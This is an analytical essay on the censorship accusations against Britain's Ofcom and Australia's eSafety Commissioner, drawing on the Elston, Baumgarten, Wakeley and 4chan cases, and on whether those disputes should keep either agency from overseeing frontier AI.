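# Censorship accusations against Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, and whether they disqualify these agencies from overseeing frontier AI

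## The two regulators, their powers and the argument against giving them AI

Ofcom in Britain and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia are public agencies that regulate online safety. They enforce legal duties on websites and apps to protect users from illegal or harmful material. Both have a content mandate, meaning the law requires them to judge, or make companies judge, what people may post or see. The biggest companies they supervise are American. Some of these companies, along with US officials and free-speech groups, accuse the two agencies of censorship, and the dispute has reached courts and legislatures on three continents.

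Meanwhile, governments are deciding who should supervise the most capable AI systems. An agency that employs investigators and can legally demand documents from technology firms is a natural candidate, but the censorship dispute is an equally natural reason to choose another body. The strength of that reason depends first on what the two agencies do, and their roles are rather different.

### The agencies

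Ofcom has a much broader remit than eSafety. Parliament created it in 2002 as the Office of Communications, and it regulates broadcasting, telecoms, post and the radio spectrum. The Online Safety Act 2023 added online safety. Under Ofcom's founding provision, the UK Parliament's *The Office of Communications* (2002), the Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, while ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland choose one member each. The same provision keeps Ofcom at a distance from government by establishing that it does not act on behalf of the Crown. The Institute for Government's *What is Ofcom?* describes it as a public corporation accountable to Parliament.

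Ofcom's money comes mostly from the industries it regulates. Ofcom (2024) explains that companies must pay it fees, that the government's Spending Review caps its total spending, and that all income from fines goes to the Treasury. So Ofcom does not make money by fining an American platform. Its largest fine as of April 2024 was the £50 million it imposed on Royal Mail in 2018 for breaking competition law, a case unrelated to speech.

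eSafety is younger and narrower. By the account in eSafety's *What we do*, it began in 2015 as the Office of the Children's eSafety Commissioner, with a focus on serious cyberbullying of children and the online spread of child sexual abuse material. Parliament then widened the remit to adults and rewrote the law as the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect on 23 January 2022, according to the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner*. The agency also runs education programmes and research, but nearly everything it does concerns online harm.

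The Commissioner is a single person appointed by the communications minister. Julie Inman Grant took the post in 2016, and ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers* records her second term, which began as the 2021 Act came into force. The federal budget funds the office, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, supports it. The founding Act, as amended by the Australian Parliament (2017), let the minister direct the Commissioner but barred the Authority from doing so. eSafety is therefore closer to government than Ofcom is, and it makes its decisions in one official's name.

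### Four kinds of power

The sharpest difference is that eSafety, unlike Ofcom, can issue removal notices, which are orders to take down or block a specific item. The notices cover bullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted material. For bullying and adult abuse, the target must normally complain to the platform first. If the platform leaves the material up, the Commissioner can order its removal, usually within 24 hours. For illegal or restricted material, eSafety can also act without a complaint (eSafety, *Online Content Scheme*, 2025).

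eSafety often does not need a formal notice to get material removed. According to its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024), staff often start by informally asking a provider to review the material under its own terms of service, because this is generally faster. Faster removal is probably good for the person under attack. But these requests are also the practice that most resembles jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress speech, and they are harder to challenge than formal orders.

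Ofcom works mainly through systems duties, which require a company to assess and reduce risks across its service rather than act on orders about individual posts. In Britain, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, every service in scope on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom has had enforcement powers since March 2025 and estimates that about 100,000 services may be in scope. Besides social media, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists dating sites, online games, discussion forums and Wikipedia.

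Defenders see a systems duty as the milder tool because it leaves the decision about each post with the company. Critics answer that a company facing a large fine will remove too much. Smith, a lawyer who has long criticised the Act's design, reports both that complaint and the opposite one, that Ofcom is too cautious and its enforcement ineffective.

Australia has just adopted a duty of the same kind. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gives the mechanics:

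- A provider must ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable.
- It must write a risk assessment at least once a year, and again before any change to the service that could add new risks.
- It must keep each assessment for six years and hand it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request.
- It need do nothing about lawful private communications between consenting adults.

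In that draft, the duty begins twelve months after Royal Assent. Until then, Australia relies on industry codes and standards, and on government expectations that Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) describes as non-binding.

The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reports that, before the draft passed, the government gave up a ministerial power to classify new online harms and exempted small businesses and religious organisations. The first concession matters for the censorship charge because it removed the most direct way for a politician to lengthen the list of harmful speech. The final law also lets individuals sue platforms, according to So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, so some enforcement will bypass the Commissioner. But her removal powers also grew, and she can now act against "nudify" apps, which generate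 fake nude images of real people. Under the draft, she does so by ordering app stores and search engines to drop them.

Both countries also require age checks. Britain uses them to protect children from particular material, above all pornography, while Australia uses them to restrict who can hold an account. Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that certain platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and that eSafety writes the guidelines on what counts as reasonable. By June 2026 the Australian government was saying that more than 5 million accounts held by under-16s were gone and that many children were still on social media, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. Britain is preparing its own under-16 ban.

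Both agencies have the last power, the information notice, which legally requires a company to hand over documents, data or answers. Ofcom used it in April 2025 to collect risk assessments from several services. It also proposed a £20,000 fine against the message board 4chan, which ignored two notices and then sued Ofcom in Washington. Refusal can also lead to criminal charges and up to two years in prison.

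In June 2026, Australian ministers proposed a bill to strengthen eSafety's power to enforce the under-16 rule by letting it require companies to hand over board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August and compared the new powers with those of the national competition and corporate regulators. X objected that the Commissioner could demand material about a service that only "may be" subject to the rule (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that the document powers could extend to parents and children. These objections concern privacy and legal certainty more than speech, and an AI regulator with similar powers would face them too.

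Maximum fines have risen steeply in Australia and were high in Britain from the start. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover. In Australia in 2021, a company could be fined up to A$555,000 for ignoring a removal notice, according to figures in eSafety's *Online Safety Act Fact sheet*. The September draft raised that to 6,000 penalty units (the unit Australian statutes use for fines), or roughly A$11 million for a company. The maximum for breaching the under-16 rule was A$49.5 million in 2024, and in June the government planned to double it to A$99 million. The government first proposed a maximum of A$109 million for breaching the new duty of care. The Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, pushed that to 5% of global revenue, which for Meta could mean something like $10 billion.

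### Three standards of free speech

American critics judge all this by the First Amendment. It bars government from restricting speech because of its content, except in a few narrow categories such as true threats, obscenity and incitement to imminent lawless action. Courts almost always strike down other content-based restrictions, however hurtful the speech.

Britain is bound by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression but allows restrictions that have a clear basis in law, serve a listed aim (such as public safety or the rights of others) and are necessary in a democratic society. In practice, judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate. Smith points out that the Act affects users' rights as well as platforms', because a platform that removes a post to meet its duties under the Act affects the Article 10 rights of the person who wrote it.

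Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court has held that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication. The court reasoned that people cannot choose a parliament without free discussion of politics. The freedom limits the laws that legislatures can pass, but it does not give anyone a personal right to speak, and it does not cover speech unrelated to politics or government. A law can still burden political speech if its purpose is legitimate and its means are proportionate.

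Guidance on adult cyber abuse from eSafety (2024) includes the example of a message that calls a particular person an ethnic slur and says they should have been killed with their ancestors. In the United States a single message like this is very probably lawful, because it neither threatens future violence nor urges anyone to commit it. In Australia it may count as adult cyber abuse if the sender likely intended serious harm, which includes psychological harm well beyond ordinary distress or anger. The Commissioner could then order its removal. In Britain Ofcom could not order the message removed, but the sender may have committed a racially aggravated public order offence. The Online Safety Act treats such offences as a priority, so the platform needs systems for removing the message quickly. An American and an Australian lawyer could agree on all the facts about the message and still disagree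 about whether removing it is censorship.

### The AI job and the case against these candidates

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Overseeing it means publicly supervising the companies that develop these models, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, setting security rules to prevent theft and tampering, requiring reports of serious incidents, and having the power to halt a model. A content regulator might seem suited to this work for practical reasons. eSafety already employs investigators, lawyers, researchers and technology experts. With a change in the statute, a regulator that can use an information notice to obtain a platform's risk assessment could use one to obtain a developer's test results. Both countries have also moved towards regulating AI. The new Australian duty covers AI chatbots, and Smith notes that the British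 Act now contains powers to bring AI-generated illegal content into scope by secondary legislation. But checking whether a chatbot exposes a child to harmful material takes different skills from checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and Australia plans a separate AI regulator.

The argument against giving Ofcom or eSafety the job has four premises:

1. An important audience regards these agencies as censors.
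2. Frontier AI oversight needs that audience's cooperation.
3. Distrust earned over speech carries over to work on AI.
4. A different body would escape it.

**Therefore:** these agencies should not get the job.

Premise 1 concerns what people believe, so the argument does not require the accusation to be true. Evidence for the premise is easy to find. When Australia's duty of care bill was about to pass, the US ambassador, David Brat, said its vague definitions of harm would push platforms "to censor lawful speech". The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028.

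But Brat and Taylor speak for different audiences, and premises 1 and 2 have to be about the same one. An Australian overseer would want American developers to open their models to testing, and might want Washington not to obstruct them. It would need Australian voters and parliamentarians to keep its statute in force. Hostility in one group does not show that the overseer has lost the help it needs from the other.

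Premise 3 is that distrust of one part of an agency's work spills over to other parts. Ofcom is a useful place to look for this effect because it has long regulated phone companies and the post. Premise 4 compares the existing agencies with a new body, and its strength depends largely on what the critics object to. If they object to officials judging speech, a new body with no mandate over content might well avoid the accusation. But it would face the same objection from the start if they object to any foreign agency that demands documents from American firms and threatens fines.

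Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion if they prefer an unpopular agency with staff and working powers to a trusted one that will take years to build. The argument could also succeed against one regulator and fail against the other, because eSafety, unlike Ofcom, orders individual posts taken down and does little outside online safety.

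## What the critics mean by censorship

People who accuse Ofcom and eSafety of censorship are making at least five different complaints:

- The regulator orders a company to take down a specific lawful post.
- It gets posts removed by asking informally, without a formal order.
- It enforces duties that lead companies to remove too much.
- It requires age checks that deter adults from lawful material.
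- It demands information about how a company moderates its users.

Some of these accusations are much better supported than others. They also differ in how much they would matter for an AI overseer, which would need the power to demand information but not powers over posts or age checks.

### An order against one post

Unlike Ofcom, eSafety can order the removal of a single post, and Chris Elston's case is the best test of how it uses that power. The dispute over its better-known order, against footage of a 2024 stabbing in a Sydney church, was mostly about removal outside Australia. Elston is a Canadian who campaigns against gender transition for children and calls himself "Billboard Chris" after the signs he wears in the street. On 28 February 2024 he read a Daily Mail article about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man who had joined a World Health Organization panel on transgender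 health. Elston linked to the article on X, called Cook a woman, and wrote that "people who belong in psychiatric wards" were drafting guidelines for others who belonged there.

Cook complained to eSafety the next day about the article and several posts. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025), staff told him that the article and most of the posts did not meet the criteria for removal. They informally asked X to look at Elston's post, and X replied that it broke no rules. On 22 March an official acting for the Commissioner issued a removal notice. X then geo-blocked the post in Australia, and X and Elston asked the tribunal to review the notice.

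The Online Safety Act sets two conditions for calling something cyber abuse of an adult:

- **Intention:** an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the poster likely intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult.
- **Offence:** an ordinary reasonable person in the target's position would regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive.

The tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Serious harm includes "serious distress", which the tribunal took to mean something like a lasting decline in a person's ability to cope with daily life, or thoughts of self-harm.

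The eSafety official had inferred Elston's intention largely from the post and its reach, reasoning that the wording mocked and degraded Cook and that someone with about 395,000 followers probably understood the harm it would do. The tribunal decides such cases afresh and can take new evidence, so it had far more to consider. It heard five days of argument and testimony, including Elston's.

Deputy President Damien O'Donovan agreed that the post was offensive and that, read alone, it looked like an attempt to wound Cook. But he set the notice aside on 1 July 2025 because the surrounding facts did not show the necessary intention. Elston had never heard of Cook before reading the article, and he refers to all transgender people by their birth sex out of conviction. He tagged the World Health Organization and not Cook, posted once, and did nothing to bring the post to Cook's attention. O'Donovan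 had no doubt that Elston was indifferent to whether he caused serious harm, but that was not enough to establish intention.

This error was central to the censorship charge. For fifteen months, eSafety blocked a comment on a public appointment without legal grounds. The block may also have done little for Cook. Elston posted about him another 31 times, and his posts about Cook drew about 6.7 million views in total.

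The evidence that eSafety was policing an opinion is weaker. The tribunal noted that staff had taken no action on another post in Cook's complaint that also appeared to misgender him. Misgendering alone therefore probably did not prompt their initial action, although the official later relied on it in the written reasons.

O'Donovan corrected the error by replacing the decision, and wrote that without the intention requirement the law would provide a "broadly available censorship tool". eSafety now has to look for evidence of intention beyond the offensiveness of the words. A spokesperson told OUTinPerth that the agency welcomed the guidance, and that this was the first tribunal review of a decision in which it had found adult cyber abuse. One reversal is almost no evidence of how often eSafety gets these decisions wrong. X and Elston also both had barristers, which most people with a blocked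 post do not have.

### A request without an order

eSafety issued only three or four formal removal notices for adult cyber abuse in the year before the tribunal examined the practice. According to evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), it sent a few hundred "complaint alerts" in a typical year. These are informal requests for a platform to review a post under its own rules.

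Celine Baumgarten, an Australian activist, posted a video on X in May 2024 that criticised a "Queer Club" at a Melbourne primary school and named the teacher who ran it. In an alert to X, eSafety said the post had shared the teacher's workplace and social media accounts and was inciting strangers to contact her. But the eSafety officer handling the complaint had concluded that the post was not cyber abuse under the Act, because it did not meet the intention condition.

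She sent the alert anyway, through the portal that X reserves for legal requests. The tribunal found that she cited section 7 of the Online Safety Act, which defines cyber abuse, as the legal basis. X blocked the post in Australia 73 minutes later and told Baumgarten it had done so to comply with local law. X restored the post in August and said the block had been an error.

When Baumgarten challenged the removal, eSafety argued that it had only made a request, so there was no decision to review. The Administrative Review Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2025 in *Baumgarten and eSafety Commissioner* (2025). It found that the alert, judged by its objective features, amounted to a removal notice, even though the officer had not meant to issue one and the alert could not have been a valid one. Baumgarten could therefore have it reviewed. The tribunal's president pointed out that otherwise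 a user would have a remedy when the regulator acted within its powers but not when it exceeded them.

The Commissioner appealed, and the Full Federal Court dismissed the appeal on 18 February 2026. Two of the three judges, writing together, went further than the tribunal on motive, calling it an "obvious inference" that the Commissioner was using the informal process to control content "without having to meet the criteria" for a notice.

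This is probably the strongest evidence for the censorship charge against either agency. In Elston's case an official misjudged whether a post met the legal threshold, whereas here staff had decided that the post didn't meet it, and an eSafety witness agreed that they still wanted it gone. The Free Speech Union of Australia's *Celine v eSafety Commissioner* calls the alert a secret removal notice, which is fair to the extent that Baumgarten learned of it only from X. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson, who called for an investigation, says the Commissioner arguably misled X about the alert's legal force. The tribunal's findings support the view that the alert was misleading, but not that the officer meant to deceive anyone.

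An alert may exert little pressure when the platform knows it is only a request. Instagram received one about the same post and left it up. X had turned down the informal request about Elston's post three months earlier. So a few hundred alerts a year does not mean a few hundred removals, and the total includes complaints about conduct that most platforms ban anyway.

Law professor Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, answers that a regulator's request still carries the authority of the state. She adds that, given Elon Musk's views of eSafety, X would probably not have removed the post so quickly if it had thought it had a choice. She objects mainly on democratic grounds, because Parliament set a high threshold to balance safety against free expression and an agency should not be able to strike a different balance by acting informally.

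eSafety defends informal notifications as a quick way to help people that also spares companies a regulatory burden. After the tribunal's ruling it changed its template to make clearer that an alert is not a legal notice and that the platform need not act. It also began to make more use of formal notifications, which tell a service about harmful material when the legal threshold is met. The court did not forbid informal requests. The third judge was inclined to think that the Commissioner may make them, and the other two left the question open. The new template should reduce the risk that a platform mistakes a request for an order. It does not stop staff from asking for the removal of posts that they could not lawfully order down.

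### Duties that lead to over-removal

Most of the argument about Britain concerns what companies do to avoid a fine. X set out its case on 1 August 2025, a week after the Online Safety Act's child-safety rules took effect. PPC Land (2025) describes the statement as the most detailed opposition from a major platform since the Act's rollout began. X called the Act's aims "laudable". But according to *Online Safety Act is putting free speech under threat, X claims* (Milmo, 2025), it said lawmakers had made a "conscientious decision" to increase censorship in the name of safety. *X Claims UK Online Safety Law Is a Threat to Free Speech* (ICT Business) reports that X also asked whether British citizens had been as aware of the trade-off as lawmakers were.

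X described Ofcom's approach as "heavy-handed" and complained of a rapid increase in enforcement resources. The company said it was complying with the Act, but that the threat of large fines could encourage platforms to remove legitimate content.

The government replied that it was "demonstrably false" that the Act compromised free speech, and that Parliament had not designed it to censor political debate (The Star's *UK government defends laws after X claims it threatens free speech* (2025)). This answers the charge about the Act's purpose better than the charge about its incentives, because a law not meant as censorship can still lead companies that fear fines to delete lawful posts. But X's point about fines was a prediction, and confirming it would require finding lawful posts that platforms removed because of the Act and would otherwise have kept.

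The incentive may be strongest for small providers. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. It also covers forums run by volunteers. A hobbyist who can't pay lawyers and moderators to draw fine distinctions, as X can, may find it easier to ban a subject or close the forum.

Australia had the same argument over its Digital Duty of Care Bill in the autumn of 2026. The government gave the public two weeks in September to comment on a draft. Ministers said the bill governed systems, not speech. An issues paper by the Australian Government (2026) had described a duty to maintain "effective systems and processes", and the communications minister, Anika Wells, called the result "a bill about what platforms do on the internet".

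Chugg (2026), in *Censorship by Proxy*, replies that a platform's systems decide what people can say and who will see it. If the law sets broad categories of harm and heavy penalties, companies will remove or bury anything doubtful, and the government can truthfully say it ordered nothing. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties likewise objects that the duty delegates censorship to private companies, which will err on the side of caution.

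Both descriptions of the law are accurate. Nobody orders platforms to remove individual posts, but the duty requires them to reduce risks from particular kinds of material, such as threats of violence or content about suicide and eating disorders (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Companies cannot do that without making decisions about speech. How clearly the law defines the harmful material matters more, because vague categories give companies more reason to remove lawful posts.

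Critics with little else in common attacked the bill on this point. Writing for a Washington technology think tank, Johnson and Ambrose called its definitions overly broad and asked for a law aimed narrowly at demonstrable harms (*Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, 2026). Christian groups feared that their teachings on gender roles and transgender people could be censored, according to The Queenslander's *Church fears Biblical teachings could be censored* (2026). The government's later exemption for religious organisations partly addressed their concern, but it did not cover secular writers with the same opinions.

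Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told the Senate inquiry that the law could lead to widespread censorship as platforms tried to avoid liability. Inman Grant, the Commissioner, answered on 10 November that she had seen no sign of over-censoring, "particularly over the past two years". *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reports her view that companies try to show users as much as possible, and that excessive removals come mostly from automated moderation without human checks.

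Her answer is only partly convincing. The new duty was not yet in force during those two years, so they are weak evidence of how companies will behave under it. Large platforms will probably rely on automated moderation to comply, which could increase the errors she described. The companies' warning is also open to doubt, since they were trying to avoid an expensive law. Inman Grant did concede to the critics that a narrower definition of harmful content would help her office enforce the law.

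### Age checks and demands for information

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes the complaint about age checks most forcefully. In *No, the UK’s Online Safety Act Doesn’t Make Children Safer Online* (2025), EFF objects that people of all ages in Britain now have to prove their age before reaching millions of websites. X's statement made a related point about adults' anonymity. Someone may be entitled to read a page and still not want to hand over an identity document or a face scan to do so.

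Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'* (2026) reports Google's warning that Australia's duty of care could bring more age checks and "intrusive monitoring" of emails and files. A Google executive said the company might have to block under-18s from Gmail.

The British government says the checks protect children, and the public seems to accept this. GB News' *Elon Musk's X warns free speech under threat* reports that a YouGov poll taken before the rules began found widespread support. But popular checks can still deter people. They clearly burden adults, though it is hard to measure how many give up, because people who turn back at an age gate leave little trace.

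Demands for information are the hardest of the five to describe as censorship, because they do not require any post to be removed. The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) accuses the Australian government of wanting "regulatory fishing expeditions", which is mainly a complaint about intrusive investigation. Chugg connects these demands to speech by arguing that a company that expects the regulator to inspect its moderation may remove lawful material in advance to look safer. This could well happen, especially if the regulator only asks why a company left something up. But the regulator could also use the same power to find out how much lawful material a company removes, which would provide the evidence that the argument about over-removal lacks.

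4chan resists Ofcom's demands on free-speech grounds, but companies sometimes resist such demands on other grounds. eSafety fined X over its answers to questions about child sexual abuse material, and X argued that Twitter's merger into X Corp had ended the obligation to reply. The Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal on 31 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*.

### Repeal, amendment and the complaint of weak enforcement

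People who agree that a law threatens speech don't necessarily agree on what to do about it. In the summer of 2025, Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, promised to repeal the British Act, which it called an assault on free speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, accused Farage of siding with the paedophile Jimmy Savile. *UK Online Safety Act risks 'seriously infringing' free speech, says X* records that Farage called this "below the belt". A campaigner writing in PoliticsHome gave a more useful reply, arguing that repeal would ignore years of evidence about child exploitation and the promotion of suicide and self-harm.

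Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, wants the Act amended, and in May 2025 it published a 41-point report on how to fix it. X also did not call for repeal in its statement, but asked for "a more balanced, collaborative approach". EFF's objection is harder to meet by amendment, because EFF opposes the government deciding what speech is permissible. The British groups Big Brother Watch and Index on Censorship campaigned against the bill before it became law, mainly over lawful speech and the privacy of messages. The Free Speech Union of Australia has worked through individual cases, and one of its representatives gave evidence for Baumgarten.

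Smith doubts that amendment can work. He expects Parliament to alternate between giving the regulator flexibility and prescribing what it must do.

Many of the people now asking for amendments want a tougher law and complain that Ofcom is too slow and timid. The Online Safety Network supports regulation and has a ten-point plan to strengthen it. In September 2026 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom's children's code had disappointed her because it read like a technical document for companies. Smith answers that the code has to be a technical document because the Act requires measures clear and detailed enough for providers to know what to do.

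Ofcom acknowledged the complaint that it works too slowly in its evidence to the committee and promised to find faster ways of working. It explained that its work takes time because it has to consult, gather evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond before it decides. These steps are among the main protections against censorship, so a demand for faster enforcement can easily become a demand to weaken them.

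Both complaints can be true. Ofcom may be slow to act against a large platform that ignores serious harm, while a small forum deletes lawful posts because its owner cannot afford to find out what the Act requires. That owner needs clearer rules, and faster fines would do little to help.

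## Whether one country's online safety law can bind companies in another

Most of the companies that resist Ofcom and eSafety have their offices, staff and servers in the United States. Whether British or Australian law "applies" to them is really three questions, which people on both sides tend to run together:

- **Coverage:** does the law claim to cover a foreign company?
- **Orders:** will a court order that company to comply?
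- **Collection:** if the company refuses, can anyone make it pay?

In March 2026 a junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about how well Ofcom's fines on adult websites were working. He replied that Ofcom could act against a service "regardless of where it is based" (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Seven months later 4chan's American lawyer, Preston Byrne, wrote in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that Ofcom "can't enforce the Online Safety Act in America". Both are probably right, because Narayan was mostly describing which services the law covers, while Byrne was describing whether Ofcom can collect its fines.

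Coverage is the easiest of the three. The British Act covers a foreign service that has a significant number of users in Britain or treats Britain as a target market, and the Australian Act covers services that people in Australia can use. Lawyers call it extraterritorial reach when one country's law applies to people or companies in another. This is ordinary in other industries. For example, a foreign carmaker that sells in Britain has to meet British safety rules. But the carmaker usually has dealers, stock and bank accounts in Britain, whereas a website with a million British users may have no assets there for a court to seize.

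### The Wakeley stabbing video

A 2024 case in Australia showed the limits of court orders. On 15 April a 16-year-old boy stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a service at a church in Wakeley, in western Sydney. The bishop survived, and police called the attack an act of terrorism. The church was streaming the service live, so footage spread almost at once.

The next day eSafety issued removal notices to Meta and X. Meta complied. The notice to X gave it 24 hours to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts that carried the video. X geo-blocked the posts, which made them unavailable only in Australia. eSafety did not accept this as removal. Anyone in Australia could still watch the video through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

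eSafety went to the Federal Court on 22 April. Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court can hear the argument properly, and it required X to hide the posts from users worldwide. Two days later eSafety's barrister told the court that X had not complied. Elon Musk, X's owner, argued in public that if one country could censor content for all countries, nothing would stop any government from controlling the whole internet.

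Kennett kept the order in place for three weeks, then refused to extend it on 13 May. His reasons in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) mostly concern the wording of the Online Safety Act, which counts material as removed when no user in Australia can see it. eSafety argued that hiding the posts worldwide was a reasonable step towards that result, because nothing else would reliably stop Australians from seeing them through VPNs. Kennett replied that this reading would let the Commissioner decide what social media users worldwide could see. Courts normally assume that a parliament does not mean to intrude on other countries' authority over their own people, a principle called the comity of nations. He therefore read "reasonable steps" as excluding worldwide removal.

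Kennett also considered whether an injunction would be effective. Experts on American law for both sides agreed that a US court would not enforce it. eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024, before a final ruling. Parliament could in principle write a clearer power to order worldwide removal. That would answer Kennett's point about the statute, but it would not make a US court more willing to enforce an order.

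This comes closer than anything else either agency has done to what critics mean when they say that foreign officials want to decide what Americans may read. But eSafety had a real problem to solve. British prosecutors later said that Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, had searched X for the Wakeley stabbing shortly before he left home. He might well have attacked them anyway, but the case suggests that violent footage can matter far from where it was filmed. It is a weaker argument for making Australia responsible for restricting it, since Britain has its own regulator and rules about terrorist material.

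### Australia's questions about child abuse material

X fared much worse in its other big Australian case. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter an information notice about child sexual abuse material on the service. Among other things, eSafety asked how quickly Twitter responded to users' reports and what tools it used to find the material. Before the answers were due, Musk merged Twitter Inc. into another of his companies, X Corp. X then left some questions blank and gave incomplete answers to others. In October 2023 eSafety fined it A$610,500. X did not pay, and in December eSafety asked the Federal Court to impose a penalty.

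X argued that the merger had ended the duty to answer, and did not base its defence on free speech. The court rejected this argument in October 2024 because X Corp is a Nevada company, and under Nevada's merger law the surviving company takes on the obligations of the one that disappears. X lost its appeal in July 2025. eSafety had warned that a win for X could let foreign companies escape their Australian obligations by merging.

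The two cases involved the same company, regulator and court, but differed mainly in what eSafety asked for. In the Wakeley case, it wanted X to change what people in other countries could see. With the information notice, it wanted X to explain to an Australian agency how X ran a service that Australians use. Nobody outside Australia lost anything because of the notice, so the comity objection hardly arose.

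That is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI overseer to demand test results from foreign developers. But 29 months passed between the notice and the end of the appeal, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms sue Ofcom

Britain's hardest case involves 4chan and Kiwi Farms, two websites that, by their own account, have no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. 4chan is an imageboard where mostly anonymous users post pictures and comments. Kiwi Farms is a discussion forum about internet culture, run by a company called Lolcow. Both describe themselves as "controversial".

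Ofcom decided that 4chan fell under the Act largely because of 4chan's own statements about its audience. The site said it had more than 20 million unique visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were British, a figure it used to sell advertising. If visitors divide the same way as users, roughly 1.4 million visitors a month were British, and only the United States supplied more.

According to the judge's opinion, quoted in law professor Eugene Volokh's Reason post *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice on 14 April 2025 asking for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, adds that Ofcom asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which a regulator needs to set a fine as a share of turnover. 4chan alleges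 that the notice threatened arrest and prison as well as a fine.

4chan did not hand over the information. On 12 August Ofcom issued a provisional notice of contravention, stating that it had reasonable grounds to think 4chan had broken the Act and proposing a penalty. According to Ofcom, 4chan replied by invoking the First Amendment and saying that Ofcom had not served the papers properly.

4chan and Lolcow then sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington on 27 August 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). The companies asked the court to declare, in effect, that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them, and to stop it from trying. They alleged that Ofcom meant its actions "to deliberately undermine the First Amendment and American competitiveness".

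According to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, their case had several parts:

- Ofcom sent its demands by email instead of through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with legal matters, so the demands had no legal effect in America.
- The Act violated the constitutional rights to free speech, to freedom from unreasonable searches, and to due process.
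- American law already protects platforms from liability for what their users post, under a provision known as Section 230.

Only some of these arguments are about speech. A company could make the arguments about service, searches and due process against any compulsory demand from abroad, and an AI developer could use most of them to resist giving a foreign agency its safety tests.

Ofcom continued its enforcement against 4chan while the lawsuit was pending. On 13 October 2025 it confirmed a fine of £20,000 for the missing information, plus £100 a day for up to sixty days. 4chan let the daily penalty reach its maximum of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000: £450,000 for the lack of age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for failings over the illegal-content risk assessment, and £20,000 for information missing from the terms of service.

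4chan owes £546,000, more than four-fifths of it over age checks for pornography. When Ofcom sent payment details again, Byrne replied with another AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… spin your wheels*).

Kiwi Farms took a different course. It geo-blocked Britain, and Ofcom suspended its inquiry into the site.

### Why the American judge dismissed the case

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026 under sovereign immunity, the rule that a foreign state and its agencies generally cannot be sued in another country's courts. He did not rule on the free-speech argument. In America, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act sets out this rule and its exceptions. Unless an exception applies, the court cannot hear the case, however strong the complaint.

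Ofcom could have immunity only if it counted as part of the British state. That was open to argument because Ofcom operates at a distance from ministers and is funded by industry, but Contreras found it close enough to government to qualify.

4chan and Lolcow relied on the commercial activity exception, which stops a government from claiming immunity when it behaves like any other business. For example, a defence ministry that orders boots and doesn't pay for them is acting as a customer, even though the boots are for an army. Contreras rejected the comparison and treated Ofcom's actions as regulation, because private businesses do not demand risk assessments from strangers and fine them for refusing.

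The companies also argued that this result was perverse, since Ofcom could threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining immune in American courts. Contreras answered that Congress had set the rules on immunity and could change them within the limits of the Constitution. A bill called the GRANITE Act would change them for what its supporters call foreign censorship. Contreras expressed "no view on whether Ofcom has violated the rights of any American citizens".

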